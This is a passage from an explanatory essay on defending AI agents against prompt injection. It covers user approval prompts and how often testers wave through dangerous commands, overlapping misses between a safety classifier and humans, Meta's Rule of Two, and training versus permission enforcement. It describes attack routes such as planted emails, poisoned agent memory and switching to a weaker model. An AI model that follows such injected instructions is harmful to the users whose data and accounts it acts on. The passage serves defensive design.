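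All of these systems also rely on someone to decide what counts as trusted, and they usually treat text the user pastes into a request as the user's own.

### Asking the user

When a policy can't settle a case, the usual solution is to ask the user. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate fell to 0% when a person reviewed the rules and every expansion. But that person was looking for bad rules, and ordinary users, who are trying to finish something else, may review less carefully.

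Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those actions are presumably harmless, so Anthropic tested what happens when one isn't. It hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

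Tiredness explains part of this. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even early on they missed more than four in five, so asking less often wouldn't be enough. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, which suggests the kind of question may matter more. They may just dislike the plans, but they are at least reading them. The testers were also working in a project that wasn't their own, and people may be more careful with their own files.

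The study also gives a real example of two checks that don't fail independently. The classifier missed 116 commands. People would have caught about 16 of those if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, but they caught six. Using both checks would have reduced the share missed only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the classifier still let 11% through. He worries less about an agent's accidents than about prompt injection, where somebody chooses the action to get it approved.

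### The Rule of Two

A developer can avoid much of this by deciding in advance which abilities an agent may combine. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of these three in one session:

- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three must be supervised by a person or some other reliable check. The rule extends the lethal trifecta, whose third part covers only communication, to actions such as deleting files and making payments.

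Meta applies it to an email assistant like the one in the inbox example. Without A, the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, so the stranger's message never reaches it. Without B, it runs in a test environment with no real data. Without C, it can send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The first option would also block email from a new client, and the second makes the assistant useless for a real inbox. The third is the most practical, but for new recipients it relies on a person's approval, and Anthropic's testers gave that kind of approval freely.

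Willison objected in his November 2025 post *New prompt injection papers* that the original diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent with no private data can still do damage, for example by posting abuse under the user's name. An exception for that pair would fix the problem, but Willison says it would make the rule less simple.

Defining the rule by session creates another gap, because a note saved in one session can bring a stranger's text into a later session that appears to have only B and C. To close the gap, a developer would have to treat the agent's own memory as untrusted input.

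Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the older principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. It doesn't claim that the rule is sufficient, and it warns that a user may confirm an action without thinking.

### Training the model or restricting it

The best argument for training is that it can help where no rule can. Only a system that understands the text can tell a reasonable item on the to-do list from a planted one, or notice that an email doesn't sound like the colleague who supposedly sent it. Training also protects the text of an answer, which tool permissions don't, and it needs no labels or policies. Recent models have become good at resisting injections. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, its latest models followed an average of 0.09% of injections with auto mode off and no other safeguards, although the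 attackers had prepared their texts against an older model.

The best argument for outside enforcement is that it works however an attack is worded. If the assistant can pay only the accounts that the user has named, no email can add another, however many the attacker sends. The restriction also still applies after a switch to a weaker model, which is how most of the successful attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 got through. OpenAI likewise tells companies that authorization controls "must remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned". An attacker can still exploit a mistake in the rules or do harm with permitted actions, but developers can read and correct the rules, which they can't do with a model's weights.

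The two also work together. Shi and colleagues found that Progent reduced the share of AgentDojo's fixed attacks that Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed from 6.8%, with no added defence, to 0.5%. For Meta-SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injections, the share fell from 4.8% to 0.3%.

Enforcement seems the better choice when a mistake would be hard to reverse and the developer can state the limit beforehand. Payments, deletions and messages to new addresses are the clearest cases, and limiting them reduces utility the least because users seldom want a stranger's email to decide any of them. A developer can't write a comparable rule for what an honest summary should contain or which of a colleague's requests deserve an answer, so for those tasks the inbox assistant still depends on how well its model interprets the emails.
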